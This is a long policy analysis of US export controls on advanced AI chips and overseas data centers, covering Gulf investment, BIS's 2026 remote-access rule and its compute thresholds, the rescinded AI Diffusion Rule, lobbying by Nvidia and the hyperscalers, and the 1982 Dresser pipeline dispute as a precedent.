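Gulf companies also invest in the United States. EnterpriseAM reports that MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that Core42 is expanding a data center in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts. The promise to match chip purchases with American investment also gives builders in the United States a stake in chip sales to the Gulf. Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* reports that Qatar's agreement also encourages reciprocal investment.

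If Washington ordered OpenAI to cut back its work at Stargate UAE, OpenAI would lose computing power, and an Emirati fund that helped pay for its growth would be unhappy too. Both could complain in Washington, and the fund could hint that it might not invest again. How much such a hint would influence officials is hard to judge because the size of the Gulf stakes is mostly unknown. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing shows no Gulf investor with 5 percent or more.

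Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute sees "a genuine lock-in effect" between the hyperscalers and the Gulf. He told EnterpriseAM shortly before the November 2026 midterms that a Democratic House might change the political conversation, but that he found a complete reversal hard to imagine. If he is right, lock-in would protect the Gulf's data centers from a future American limit as well as from Democratic critics.

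Both explanations can be true, but BIS's decision on G42's status in April 2027 may help show which matters more. An administration that mainly wants legal control should insist on putting Americans in charge of G42, or let its status lapse. If the commercial partnership matters more, BIS is more likely to renew the status while G42 remains Emirati, in return for more investment. A sale to American owners would be less conclusive than it seems, because the new owners would be subject to American law but would also have bought a company whose value depends on getting more chips.

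## Can American rules reach data centers that no American company runs?

Washington could offer chips to the Gulf on terms that favored American operators, but many of the chips in Southeast Asia arrived before it had settled on any terms. After BIS tightened controls on exports to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review. Companies built data centers there to sell computing power to customers in China, which seemed lawful at the time.

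If a data center has no American owner or operator, the nationality principle gives Washington nobody there to command. But Washington still has a claim on the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to make the most of that claim in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, with public comments to follow.

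### 758 chips

The main part of the rule is a license requirement that applies to data centers in every foreign country. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The restricted places are Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case, and its usual license exceptions don't apply.

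To find a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96

So it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. With their servers and cooling, they would draw roughly a megawatt, about a hundredth of the imaginary campus's power.

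This is a low threshold. The 50,000 H100s in the earlier example took 60 days to perform 10^26 operations. At the same efficiency, 758 of them would need almost eleven years. But BIS also wants to restrict running advanced models, which takes far fewer chips than training them. National Law Review compares the threshold with the Biden administration's abandoned framework, which would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, more than twice this threshold.

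The threshold will also become stricter even if BIS does nothing, because newer chips have more computing power. It takes only 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips to exceed it, or four of the racks Nvidia sells with a version of that chip.

BIS adds up the access that an operator provides through "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the requirement simply by spreading a customer across several of them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes them as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia, and the two sites are linked in this way, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the operator needs a license.

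The rule is less clear when a site has several customers. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s at one site. Each has access to about 7.9 million TPP, for a total of 15.8 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds no clear answer in the rule on whether the operator must add the two companies' totals together.

The threshold may also leave a gap because it applies to what each data center provides. A Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any of them crossing it. Splitting the chips this way would work poorly for training one large model, since they would have to exchange data constantly over long distances. It would work better for running finished models, because each site could serve its own users.

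### When the customer will not answer

A server maker in Taiwan may not know who will rent the machines it sells to a data center in Jakarta. Under many rules that depend on what the seller knows, it would have a reason not to ask, but BIS has tried to remove that reason.

Before selling, the supplier must obtain information about how the data center checks its customers. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership, so that a Chinese company can't escape the rule by spinning off its foreign business. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knows about the prohibited use, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping. It must also warn the buyer that switching to the prohibited use later requires authorization, as National Law Review explains.

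Data center operators also have to check whom their customers serve. BIS also counts computing sold to an unrestricted customer if that customer trains a model for a restricted-country company, helps train one, or provides one to such a company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises operators that they may need to rewrite their contracts to get this information.

This could affect an ally's AI company that does no work in China. If an Indonesian company rented 1,000 H100s and used them to run its chatbot for a Chinese retailer, the data center's operator would need to find out how much of that computing was for the retailer. The operator and the server maker may both have trouble finding out.

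BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. WilmerHale reports that the system must be used only for recommendations and must not generate new content, and that the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. The exception spares a large and fairly harmless business, but it is difficult to police because an operator can see how many chips a customer has rented much more easily than whether the customer uses some of them overnight to train a chatbot.

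### Chips that are already there

The requirement also applies to data centers that bought their chips before the rule existed, because BIS counts a change to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the requirement binds whoever possesses the chips, including a company that had no part in the original sale. If a local operator in Bangkok buys used Nvidia servers from another local company and rents them to a Chinese developer, the operator may need the US government's permission.

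An operator that was already providing "significant" computing power to restricted-country companies has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if it wants to continue. Applying by then is not enough, so the operator depends on how quickly BIS acts as well as on what it decides.

The text is weaker than the deadline suggests. BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose, although it probably meant the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. According to WilmerHale, BIS also did not identify which prohibition the license would lift. BIS says an operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", so it is threatening to withhold future chips rather than claiming it can shut off the ones the operator already has.

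Since October 2023, BIS rules have required a license for chips sent to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now makes the bolder claim that this requirement already covered a data center if a company from a restricted country bought the data center's chips or remotely used more than half of its computing. It tells companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Many of them will be surprised, given BIS's earlier advice on cloud services. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

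The claim could still give Washington leverage over data centers that no American company runs. If BIS is right, some chips in Southeast Asia were exported there illegally, and General Prohibition Ten could make it unlawful to use or service them. A foreign company would have good grounds to fight this, because it relied on what BIS itself had said.

### American companies are exempt from one part

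The second part of the rule now requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS says these countries present an unacceptable risk that someone will divert the chips to prohibited users. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

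American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are exempt from this requirement if the supplier sends BIS detailed monthly reports. WilmerHale finds no such exemption in the worldwide data center control.

| | Worldwide data center control | Five-country requirement |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Computing for restricted-country companies | The chips' destination |
| Minimum size | More than 12,000,000 TPP of access | No such threshold |
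| American recipients or operators | Not exempt | Exempt, with monthly reports |
| Other main exception | Commercial recommender systems | None based on use |

Suppose Microsoft and a Malaysian company are building data centers on neighboring plots. Microsoft can import its chips without waiting for a license, while the Malaysian company has to apply for one. Each would need permission to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer.

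The difference makes sense if BIS trusts American companies to keep track of their chips but doesn't want anyone selling large amounts of computing to China. It also gives American companies a commercial advantage, because customers who need machines soon will prefer a supplier that doesn't have to wait for Washington's approval. The exemption could therefore gradually shift computing in these countries to operators that Washington can command directly. This is an inference from incentives, and it is too early to see any such shift.

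President Trump recently said he may restrict the data centers that American companies operate abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, though it is unclear what policy might follow. If he did, local operators would presumably take some of the business, and Washington would have to rely more on controls on the chips.

Data centers in the United States have a larger advantage. National Law Review notes that the rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in the United States. Washington may have other ways to stop that company. Even so, an operator in Singapore could reasonably object that it has lost a customer that a competitor in Virginia may still serve.

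### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company that buys Nvidia chips, is the kind of operator BIS has in mind. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, says the American government has reportedly wanted to add Megaspeed to the Entity List. The list covers foreign companies and people who can receive certain goods under American jurisdiction only with a license, which BIS often refuses. The report is secondhand and does not establish that Megaspeed broke any rule.

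Even with good evidence of prohibited use, Washington could not threaten an operator of this kind as it could an American hyperscaler, because the operator may have no American parent and few American assets.

American rules can reach the operator through its suppliers. The five-country requirement lets BIS refuse chips for the operator's sites in Malaysia or Indonesia, and the worldwide control lets it do so elsewhere if the supplier knows about the Chinese customers. An Entity List designation would be broader, since it can cover many other controlled goods and some software. Any of these measures would hurt a company that is trying to grow much more than one that already has the chips it needs and is content to rent them out until they wear out.

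A company with a Singapore address is still restricted if its ultimate parent is Chinese. But an operator that really is Singaporean can buy American chips for unrestricted customers, subject to the license for its location. BIS therefore needs to know whom such an operator serves, and it has to rely on people who could lose something by disclosing that.

### Can BIS make it stick?

WilmerHale's doubts about the legal authority for the rule apply more to some parts of it than to others. Congress clearly authorized BIS to require licenses for chip exports, and BIS has long considered what a buyer will do with controlled goods. Refusing to let Nvidia supply a data center that serves Chinese companies is a fairly ordinary use of that power. Treating a rental contract as a transfer is much less ordinary, because the chips don't move and the operator still has them.

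The rule's origins won't reassure anyone who doubts its legal basis. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. Any officials who opposed it may be less eager to enforce its most legally doubtful parts.

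Even if a court held that renting out installed chips was not a transfer, BIS could still refuse a foreign operator licenses for new ones. Most operators want to buy the next generation of chips, so they have a reason to comply with a demand that BIS might not be able to defend in court. The legal question matters more for an operator that has no plans to expand.

BIS would also have to find out what was happening. It has put much of that work on suppliers, who must collect records from data centers that BIS can't easily visit. This is sensible because BIS has few inspectors, but suppliers earn money from the sale and usually see only the paperwork their customers choose to send.

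The presumption of knowledge works well against a data center that refuses to answer, but less well against one that lies. If an operator in Jakarta produces a convincing but false list of Indonesian customers, the server maker may have no reason to doubt it, and is unlikely to be punished for being deceived if it made proper checks. The operator has broken the rule, but it is the party American officials find hardest to reach.

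### Malaysia asks for the numbers

The host government can reach that operator much more easily. It can inspect the site, demand customs and electricity records, and revoke the permits a data center needs. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. He seems to have announced this shortly before BIS published the rule, so the announcement may reflect earlier American pressure or Malaysia's own worries about electricity.

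The two figures are more useful together. If a data center declares 5,000 H100s but uses enough power for 15,000, someone should visit it. If it imported 15,000 but uses only enough power for 5,000, the other 10,000 may be idle or may have left the country. Neither figure identifies the customers, and the report doesn't say whether Malaysia would share the data with BIS.

Washington has given these governments a reason to cooperate. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Commerce may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status in the export control system, and it may add the companies and people involved to the Entity List.

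Import restrictions would punish a country's exporters because its government failed to police its data centers. Singapore, for example, could lose sales of goods unrelated to chips over a data center that no American company runs. This is closer to how Washington treated Seoul and Taipei in the 1970s than to an order to Amazon. When there is no American operator and suppliers can't see enough of what happens in the data center, Washington is again dealing with an allied government. Thailand is a treaty ally and Singapore a close security partner, so officials would have to decide how much friction with them to accept over the data centers' Chinese customers.

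### Could an operator use other chips?

An operator that wants to escape the rule might look for hardware without American chips, since buying servers from a foreign manufacturer doesn't help if they contain Nvidia chips. Under BIS's *de minimis* rules, a foreign product with only a small share of controlled American content can fall outside the agency's jurisdiction, but BIS has removed that exemption for anyone who knows the product will go to the prohibited use.

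Chips designed outside the United States are a more serious alternative, but BIS can often regulate those too. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. Under that rule, a chip designed in Brazil and made in Taiwan may fall within American jurisdiction because the factory uses American technology.

BIS also tightened the rules for chip factories. It presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled data center chips, and factories now have fewer ways to show otherwise. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that designers based outside Taiwan and two favored groups of countries can't qualify as "authorized" and will face immediate disruption unless they already have a separate approved status. This affects Israel, a close American partner with its own chip designers. The rules are meant to stop Chinese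 companies from having their designs made abroad, but they also give Washington some say over other countries' attempts to replace Nvidia.

BIS has warned that using some chips made in China may itself violate its rules, but it has little power over a factory in Shanghai or an operator that never buys American hardware. This way around the rules has been mostly theoretical so far, since Epoch AI found no evidence of significant Huawei sales outside China. Huawei might find more foreign buyers if American chips come with too many conditions. In the 1970s Brazil could turn to West Germany for what American companies were not allowed to sell. Operators today have a worse alternative, and Washington will lose its leverage through chips if that changes.

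### The host's own AI company

The worldwide control limits Chinese use of allied compute but not the ally's own AI work. A Malaysian company could train a model of any size on American chips in Malaysia without triggering the control, as long as the work was not for a company from a restricted country.

The five-country requirement comes closer to a limit on the host, because it applies whatever the buyer plans to do. BIS could use it to refuse chips to Malaysia's leading AI company, or license them on condition that the company stay below a certain size. BIS's stated reasons don't suggest that it wants to do either. If it did refuse, the Malaysian company could rent from Microsoft, which needs no license to bring the chips in because American companies are exempt. Washington would then need another order to restrict Microsoft's service to that customer.

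BIS could also rewrite the worldwide control to cover any company that exceeds an agreed limit on training. Suppliers could collect the same kinds of records, and the rules on linked data centers would make it harder to divide a training run among several sites. But the control uses TPP, which measures the capacity a customer can use at one time. Renting 758 H100s for a week therefore counts the same as renting them for a year, even though the longer rental allows 52 times as much computing. A limit on training would also have to count the hours.

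Getting help from the host country would also be harder. Malaysia can protect its access to American chips by reporting a data center that secretly serves Chinese customers. But if the company over the limit were Malaysia's own AI champion, training with the government's approval, the officials who collect the import and power figures would have a strong reason to keep them from Washington.

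## When American companies resist, do they win?

If Washington can order an American operator to act, it doesn't have to wait for Malaysian officials to share their figures. But the operator's lawyers and lobbyists can start fighting an order long before anyone signs it. The AI Diffusion Rule is the best test of how such a fight ends. BIS published it in January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, to limit how much computing power many friendly countries could acquire. BIS wrote much of that limit as conditions on the companies that would build there, but those companies never had to comply.

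### Where each country stood

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed the requirement for countries the bureau trusted.

It placed the fewest restrictions on 18 partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in these countries could generally get chips there without a license if they certified that they would follow certain rules. Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, stayed under the strict controls they already faced. Every other country fell in between, including the Gulf states, India, Israel, Singapore and some NATO members, such as Poland and Portugal.

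A buyer in the middle group of countries, which included some U.S. allies, could import about 1,700 H100s' worth of computing power a year without a license. Larger orders needed a license and counted against a national allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. BIS could double the allocation if the country's government promised to protect the chips. A company that won BIS's approval for a particular country could install about 320,000 H100s' worth there by 2027. BIS chose that figure to keep such a company's clusters about 12 months, or roughly one generation, behind what it expected the most advanced models to need.

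Companies from the United States and the 18 partners could apply for a broader approval to build data centers in any country except the restricted ones. In return, the Bureau of Industry and Security limited where they could put their computing power. A company could place at most 25 percent of its total outside the favored group, and at most 7 percent in any one country there. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

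One further condition closely resembled the order officials would want to give on the imaginary campus. Without BIS's permission, an approved company could not train one of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) outside the favored countries, or rent out computing for that purpose to a company from outside those countries. The American operator would have had to refuse to let the tenant train such a model if the campus were near Warsaw, but not if it were near Seoul, where the tenant could have trained any model.

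### A company with a million chips

Suppose an approved American company owned 1,000,000 identical chips. It would have faced these limits:

| Location | Limit | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | 500,000 or more |
| All other countries together | At most 50% | 500,000 |
| All countries outside the favored group | At most 25% | 250,000 |
| Any one country outside the favored group | At most 7% | 70,000 |

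The company could have put 70,000 chips each in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and India, for a total of 210,000. It would then have had room for only 40,000 more in the rest of the middle group. It could have put another 250,000 in the favored partners, or even all of those in Japan, because the 7 percent limit did not apply there.

The Bureau of Industry and Security measured the shares in TPP, so more powerful chips counted for more. An Nvidia B300 has about 3.4 times the TPP of an H100. If the 70,000 chips in the UAE were B300s and the other 930,000 were H100s, the UAE would hold about 20 percent of the company's computing power. To stay within 7 percent, the company could have kept only about 21,700 B300s there. A company therefore couldn't satisfy the rule by keeping its old chips at home and sending the new ones abroad.

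As a limit on a country, though, the 7 percent cap was rather loose. If the company bought another million chips and installed them all in the United States, it could double the number it had in the UAE. Five companies of the original size could together have put 350,000 chips there. The cap also counted only chips owned by a company, its parents and its subsidiaries. On the imaginary campus, a local fund owns the chips, so they would not have counted toward the American operator's 7 percent, although the fund and the operator would both have needed approval.

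### Why BIS never enforced it

BIS gave companies until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, so that they could prepare and send comments. The delay also gave opponents four months to lobby a new administration that had no stake in the rule. That May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster says the decision came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

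Nvidia and other chipmakers had lobbied against the controls, according to Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*. Oracle, which builds data centers abroad, objected too. Foreign governments complained that the controls shut them out of technology they needed, and some members of Congress feared that these countries would buy Chinese chips instead. In Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls the end of the rule "a great reversal of a wrong policy".

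Nvidia may not have been the reason the rule was cancelled, because the same administration had just acted against the company's interests. In April 2025 it restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier American rules. Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025) reports that the new restrictions included no grace period for existing stock or pending orders. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory.

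In May, unlike in April, Nvidia had support from friendly governments with money to spend. Under a plan Washington and the UAE agreed on that month, American companies could have installed up to 400,000 advanced chips there in a single year. To do that within the 7 percent cap, they would have needed about 5.7 million similar chips worldwide. BIS could have granted exceptions, but a president who wanted to make such deals had an obvious reason to drop the caps.

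I think the change of administration mattered most. Nvidia and the Gulf governments wanted more chip sales as much in January as in May, but the Biden administration still published the rule. A new president alone doesn't explain why this rule was dropped while many of the controls on China stayed. Demand from partner countries probably explains more of that difference than corporate lobbying does. It is hard to separate the two influences because the companies and the partner governments were asking for the same thing at the same time.

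The companies also won before the rule was repealed. It stayed on the books, unenforced, until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. According to Holland & Knight, the rescission removed the general worldwide license requirement, the control on model weights, and the data center approval program, which contained the geographic caps.

### The rule Nvidia could not stop

BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule in the same document that restricted remote access by Chinese companies. Nvidia had lobbied against the new restrictions, arguing that they would backfire on the United States (The Tech Portal, citing Gizmodo), but this time it failed to stop them.

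It was a bad week for Nvidia to ask Washington to trust its judgment about overseas customers. Huang resigned on November 12, as ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* reports, and BIS released the rule within days. He had come under scrutiny for his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. US intelligence officials reportedly suspected her of working for China, though NPR said in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) that it had not verified the claims. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

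The scandal may have affected when the rule came more than whether it came. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and the House had already passed its bill on remote access by a large majority. The Tech Portal also cites a Reuters report, from the day Huang resigned, that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad before a rule arrived.

The government was also divided, which can help a company if the officials who favor it prevail. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that Commerce had been slow to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Because the Treasury and the National Security Council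 were in charge of writing the rule, Nvidia could no longer count on a reluctant Commerce Department to delay it.

Nvidia lost this fight even though Trump still liked much of its argument. On the day the rule came out, he said that selling less advanced chips was "a good thing, not a bad thing", as CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports. He was also leaving for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

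This rule also differed from the Diffusion Rule in two ways unrelated to the scandal. Its main target was China, so Nvidia could not present it chiefly as an insult to America's friends, although the five-country requirement did affect some of them. And BIS put it into force immediately on publication, which gave Nvidia no time to organize, as with the April 2025 restrictions on the H20. Three cases are too few to prove much, but announcing a rule four months before it takes effect probably makes it less likely to survive.

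Nvidia can still try to change the rule. BIS can amend it, and Morrison Foerster gives January 19, 2027, as the deadline for comments. The rule's scope may have narrowed before publication. The Information had reported that it would also cover Norway and South Africa, but neither is among the five countries in the published rule. It isn't publicly known whether a company, a foreign government or another department got them removed, or whether the report was wrong.

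### Why Microsoft and Nvidia disagree

So far "the companies" has mostly meant Nvidia. A chipmaker earns money from every chip it sells, so it has little reason to care whether the buyer is Microsoft or a Malaysian competitor. A hyperscaler like Microsoft cares a good deal, because the Malaysian company may take its customers and, when chips are scarce, also competes with it for Nvidia's next shipment.

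This disagreement became public over the GAIN AI Act, a bipartisan proposal that its supporters tried to attach to the annual defense bill in 2025. According to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia May Have Just Scored Big In DC*, a company seeking a license to export advanced AI chips to China or another country of concern would first have had to certify that American customers had priority in buying them.

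Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and the bill would restrict competition worldwide. Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill. They would have lost nothing if Nvidia sold fewer chips to China, and might have received their own chips sooner.

The White House sided with Nvidia. Huang met Trump and Republican senators on December 3, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). He told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first". The bill he was trying to stop rested on nearly the same principle. Lawmakers left the bill out of the defense legislation. Huang called that decision "wise" and the bill "even more detrimental" than the Diffusion Rule, according to *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*, a Bloomberg report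 carried by The Straits Times.

Microsoft and Amazon failed to get the GAIN AI Act through Congress, but they soon got much of what it promised. BIS's January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China protected American orders from delay. Under the Federal Register text, exporters also had to show that the sales would not divert factory capacity from American customers' chips. In return, Nvidia regained access to the Chinese market, at least on paper. But BIS can withdraw these protections whenever it likes, whereas repealing the GAIN AI Act would have taken another act of Congress.

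The four disputes turned out as follows.

| Measure | Company positions | White House or administration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Chipmakers and Oracle against | Biden for, Trump against | BIS never enforced it |
| H20 restrictions, April 2025 | Costly for Nvidia | For | Took effect at once, eased in August |
| GAIN AI Act, December 2025 | Nvidia against, Microsoft and Amazon for | Against | Left out of the defense bill |
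| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Nvidia against | Treasury and National Security Council for, Commerce slower | Took effect at once |

In every row, the result followed the position of the administration in office when the measure was due to take effect or Congress was deciding on it. This suggests that a company wins by persuading the president or by wanting what he already wants, but the table doesn't show which. Huang had unusual access to Trump, and their meetings very likely had some effect. But the August change on the H20 looks more like a bargain than a surrender by either side, because Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell to China if the government took 15 percent of the sales.

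### What would unite them?

An official who wanted to limit an ally's compute would do well to keep the American companies divided. The five-country requirement shows one way to do this, because it exempts American companies. A hyperscaler that hopes to win customers in Malaysia has little reason to fight the requirement, even if Nvidia dislikes the delay to its sales.

The Diffusion Rule was harder on the hyperscalers. They could gain from restrictions on foreign rivals, but the 7 percent cap also applied to their own data centers. A company planning a huge campus in Abu Dhabi would have had the same complaint as Nvidia, which hoped to sell it the chips.

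Like the Diffusion Rule, an effective limit on an ally would have to restrict American companies too. Suppose Washington and the ally agree on a limit of 500,000 advanced chips, and the ally already has that many. If BIS then refuses chips only to local operators, Microsoft can bring in another 100,000 and rent them to the ally's AI company. Exempting Microsoft would win its support but make the limit ineffective. If BIS stopped Microsoft too, then Microsoft, Nvidia and the ally would all want the limit loosened.

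Washington might still turn the hyperscalers against one another, for example by giving each a share of the 500,000 chips. A company with a large share might then defend the limit against newcomers. This is speculation, since no such system has operated. But in the nearest case, the Diffusion Rule, the companies and partner governments got their way before the caps applied to anyone.

### Obeying while lobbying

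Large companies seem to behave quite differently once a rule binds them. Nvidia hated the H20 restrictions and had no other buyers for the chip, but it wrote off $4.5 billion rather than ship the stock in defiance of the rule. Asianet Newsable reports that China provided $4.03 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the third quarter of 2023, about 22 percent of the total. Two years later, after Washington had let H20 sales resume, the chip brought in only about $50 million in a quarter. The Chinese government was also discouraging purchases by then, so not all of the fall came from Nvidia's compliance, but the company plainly gave up a lot of business.

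Recent penalties on American companies look small beside these amounts. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 and agreed to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. In 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Nvidia's write-down from following the rules was almost 18 times the Applied Materials penalty.

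This doesn't mean Nvidia could have profited by ignoring the H20 rule. The maximum fine grows with the value of the sale, and in both settlements the penalty exceeded the value of the sales involved. Prison sentences and an export ban were also possible. Nvidia sells controlled chips all over the world, so it needs BIS's goodwill every month.

The Cadence and Applied Materials cases show that well-known American companies sometimes break export rules. Both companies settled several years after the sales in question. A fine that late would be a poor remedy for breaking a limit on a training run that lasts two months.

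Companies that obey the rules also look for legal ways to keep selling. Nvidia, for example, designed the H20 chip to fall within the earlier limits, and BIS then had to restrict it separately. A cloud company could similarly get around a limit on training runs by helping the ally's AI company split its work into pieces that each fall below the threshold. Officials would need to keep revising the rule, and each revision would give the companies another chance to lobby.

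The Megaspeed case shows the value and limits of cooperation. In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and by June Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments that NPR and ETV Bharat describe. A month is quick for a large company to drop such a valuable customer. But Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, The Tech Portal reports, and Nvidia's refusal to sell more did not remove the chips already in Malaysian data centers.

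An American operator could switch those machines off, but it would lose money every month they stayed off. Suppose the operator of the imaginary campus refused an order to idle half its machines, and the worst it faced was a fine the size of the Applied Materials penalty. Refusing would keep nearly $100 million a month in revenue, enough to cover the fine in less than three months.

Whether the company had more to fear would depend on the law behind the order. An emergency order would be hard to defy, but one that treated a new use of installed chips as a transfer would face the legal doubts WilmerHale raised about the November rule. Even then, a hyperscaler that needs licenses for data centers in many other countries would be reckless to keep one campus running while it argued. It would more likely stop the tenant's machines and ask the White House for permission to restart them.

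## What can a host government do about American orders?

A hyperscaler that received an American shutdown order would probably obey it and then lobby against it. But its campus is in the host country, whose government can also give it orders. In the closest precedent, a 1982 dispute over gas equipment, the US government told an American company's French subsidiary to stop work, and the French government told it to continue.

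### Three compressors for Riga

Western European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to their countries. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blocked American sales to the project, which stopped General Electric from exporting the rotors for the Europeans' compressors (Congressional Research Service, 1982). In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made such equipment under American licenses.

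One of the subsidiaries was Dresser (France), a French corporation that Dresser Industries of Dallas owned through a company in Liechtenstein, according to *Dresser Industries* (Appleton 1984). It had agreed to supply 21 compressors, using technology licensed from its parent in 1976. The Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982), which favored the sanctions, reported that the French government had ordered the company to keep making and shipping them. Dresser said its French employees faced civil and criminal penalties if they refused.

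On August 26 Dresser (France) shipped three compressors to Riga, then a Soviet port. Two hours after the ship sailed, the Commerce Department asked for an order denying the company all American exports, and got it that day. Commerce did the same to the French contractor Creusot-Loire. A senior official accused Creusot-Loire of having "aided, encouraged and abetted" the shipment, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. In September and October, Commerce penalized companies in Italy, Scotland and West Germany over another ten turbines.

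Washington also ordered Dresser to restrict the French engineers' access to design data on the company's computer, Noam reports in *Electronic Publishing and Information Flows*. The engineers had the factory and the French government's support, but the parent company controlled information they used. A cloud company could do much the same to an allied customer today.

The United States soon eased the penalties. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. softens ban* reports that Reagan moved within about a week to avoid a serious breach with the allies. On September 7, Commerce narrowed the order against Dresser (France) to oil and gas technology. Reagan lifted the pipeline controls altogether on November 13.

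### Who won?

The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, had sent Washington a formal objection in August (European Community 1982). It argued that a company's nationality depends on where it is incorporated and has its registered office, so Dresser (France) was French. It added that goods and technology have no nationality. It also pointed out that American law limited when American companies could join other countries' boycotts, yet Washington was now asking European companies to join an American one.

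The Reagan administration replied that ownership and control should decide the matter, and testimony from within Dresser supported its case. The head of the company's compressor division, who worked under the Dallas parent, testified that he could have told the French subsidiary to obey either government, and he chose the French one. The administration also accused Dresser of encouraging the French government to issue its order.

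If that was true, the company used the host's order as an excuse to do what it wanted. A hyperscaler that disliked an American order could do the same by quietly asking the host government to forbid it to comply.

American courts never settled the argument over nationality, because the dispute ended before they had to. Dresser asked a federal court twice to suspend the penalties, and the court refused both times without deciding whether Washington had authority over the French company.

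Reagan presented the end of the sanctions as an agreement among allies. In a radio address, he said the allies had promised to sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied alternatives, to strengthen controls on strategic exports and to monitor financial dealings with Moscow (Reagan Library, 1982). France announced that it was not a party to the agreement. A reporter told Reagan that the Europeans "gave up pretty much nothing", which he denied (Reagan Library, 1982).

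The Europeans made some concessions on future trade but kept the existing pipeline contracts, which were the subject of the dispute. Appleton calls the American sanctions an "overwhelming failure". That seems right about the pipeline, though the sanctions might have hurt the penalized companies more if they had lasted for years.

One reason for the failure was that Europe had a substitute for the missing American part. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* judged that the French company Alsthom would most likely make 40 rotors of General Electric's design, and that the Soviet Union would have much difficulty only if it had to rely mainly on its own resources. Nvidia's chips differ from the rotors in that no French company can currently make them.

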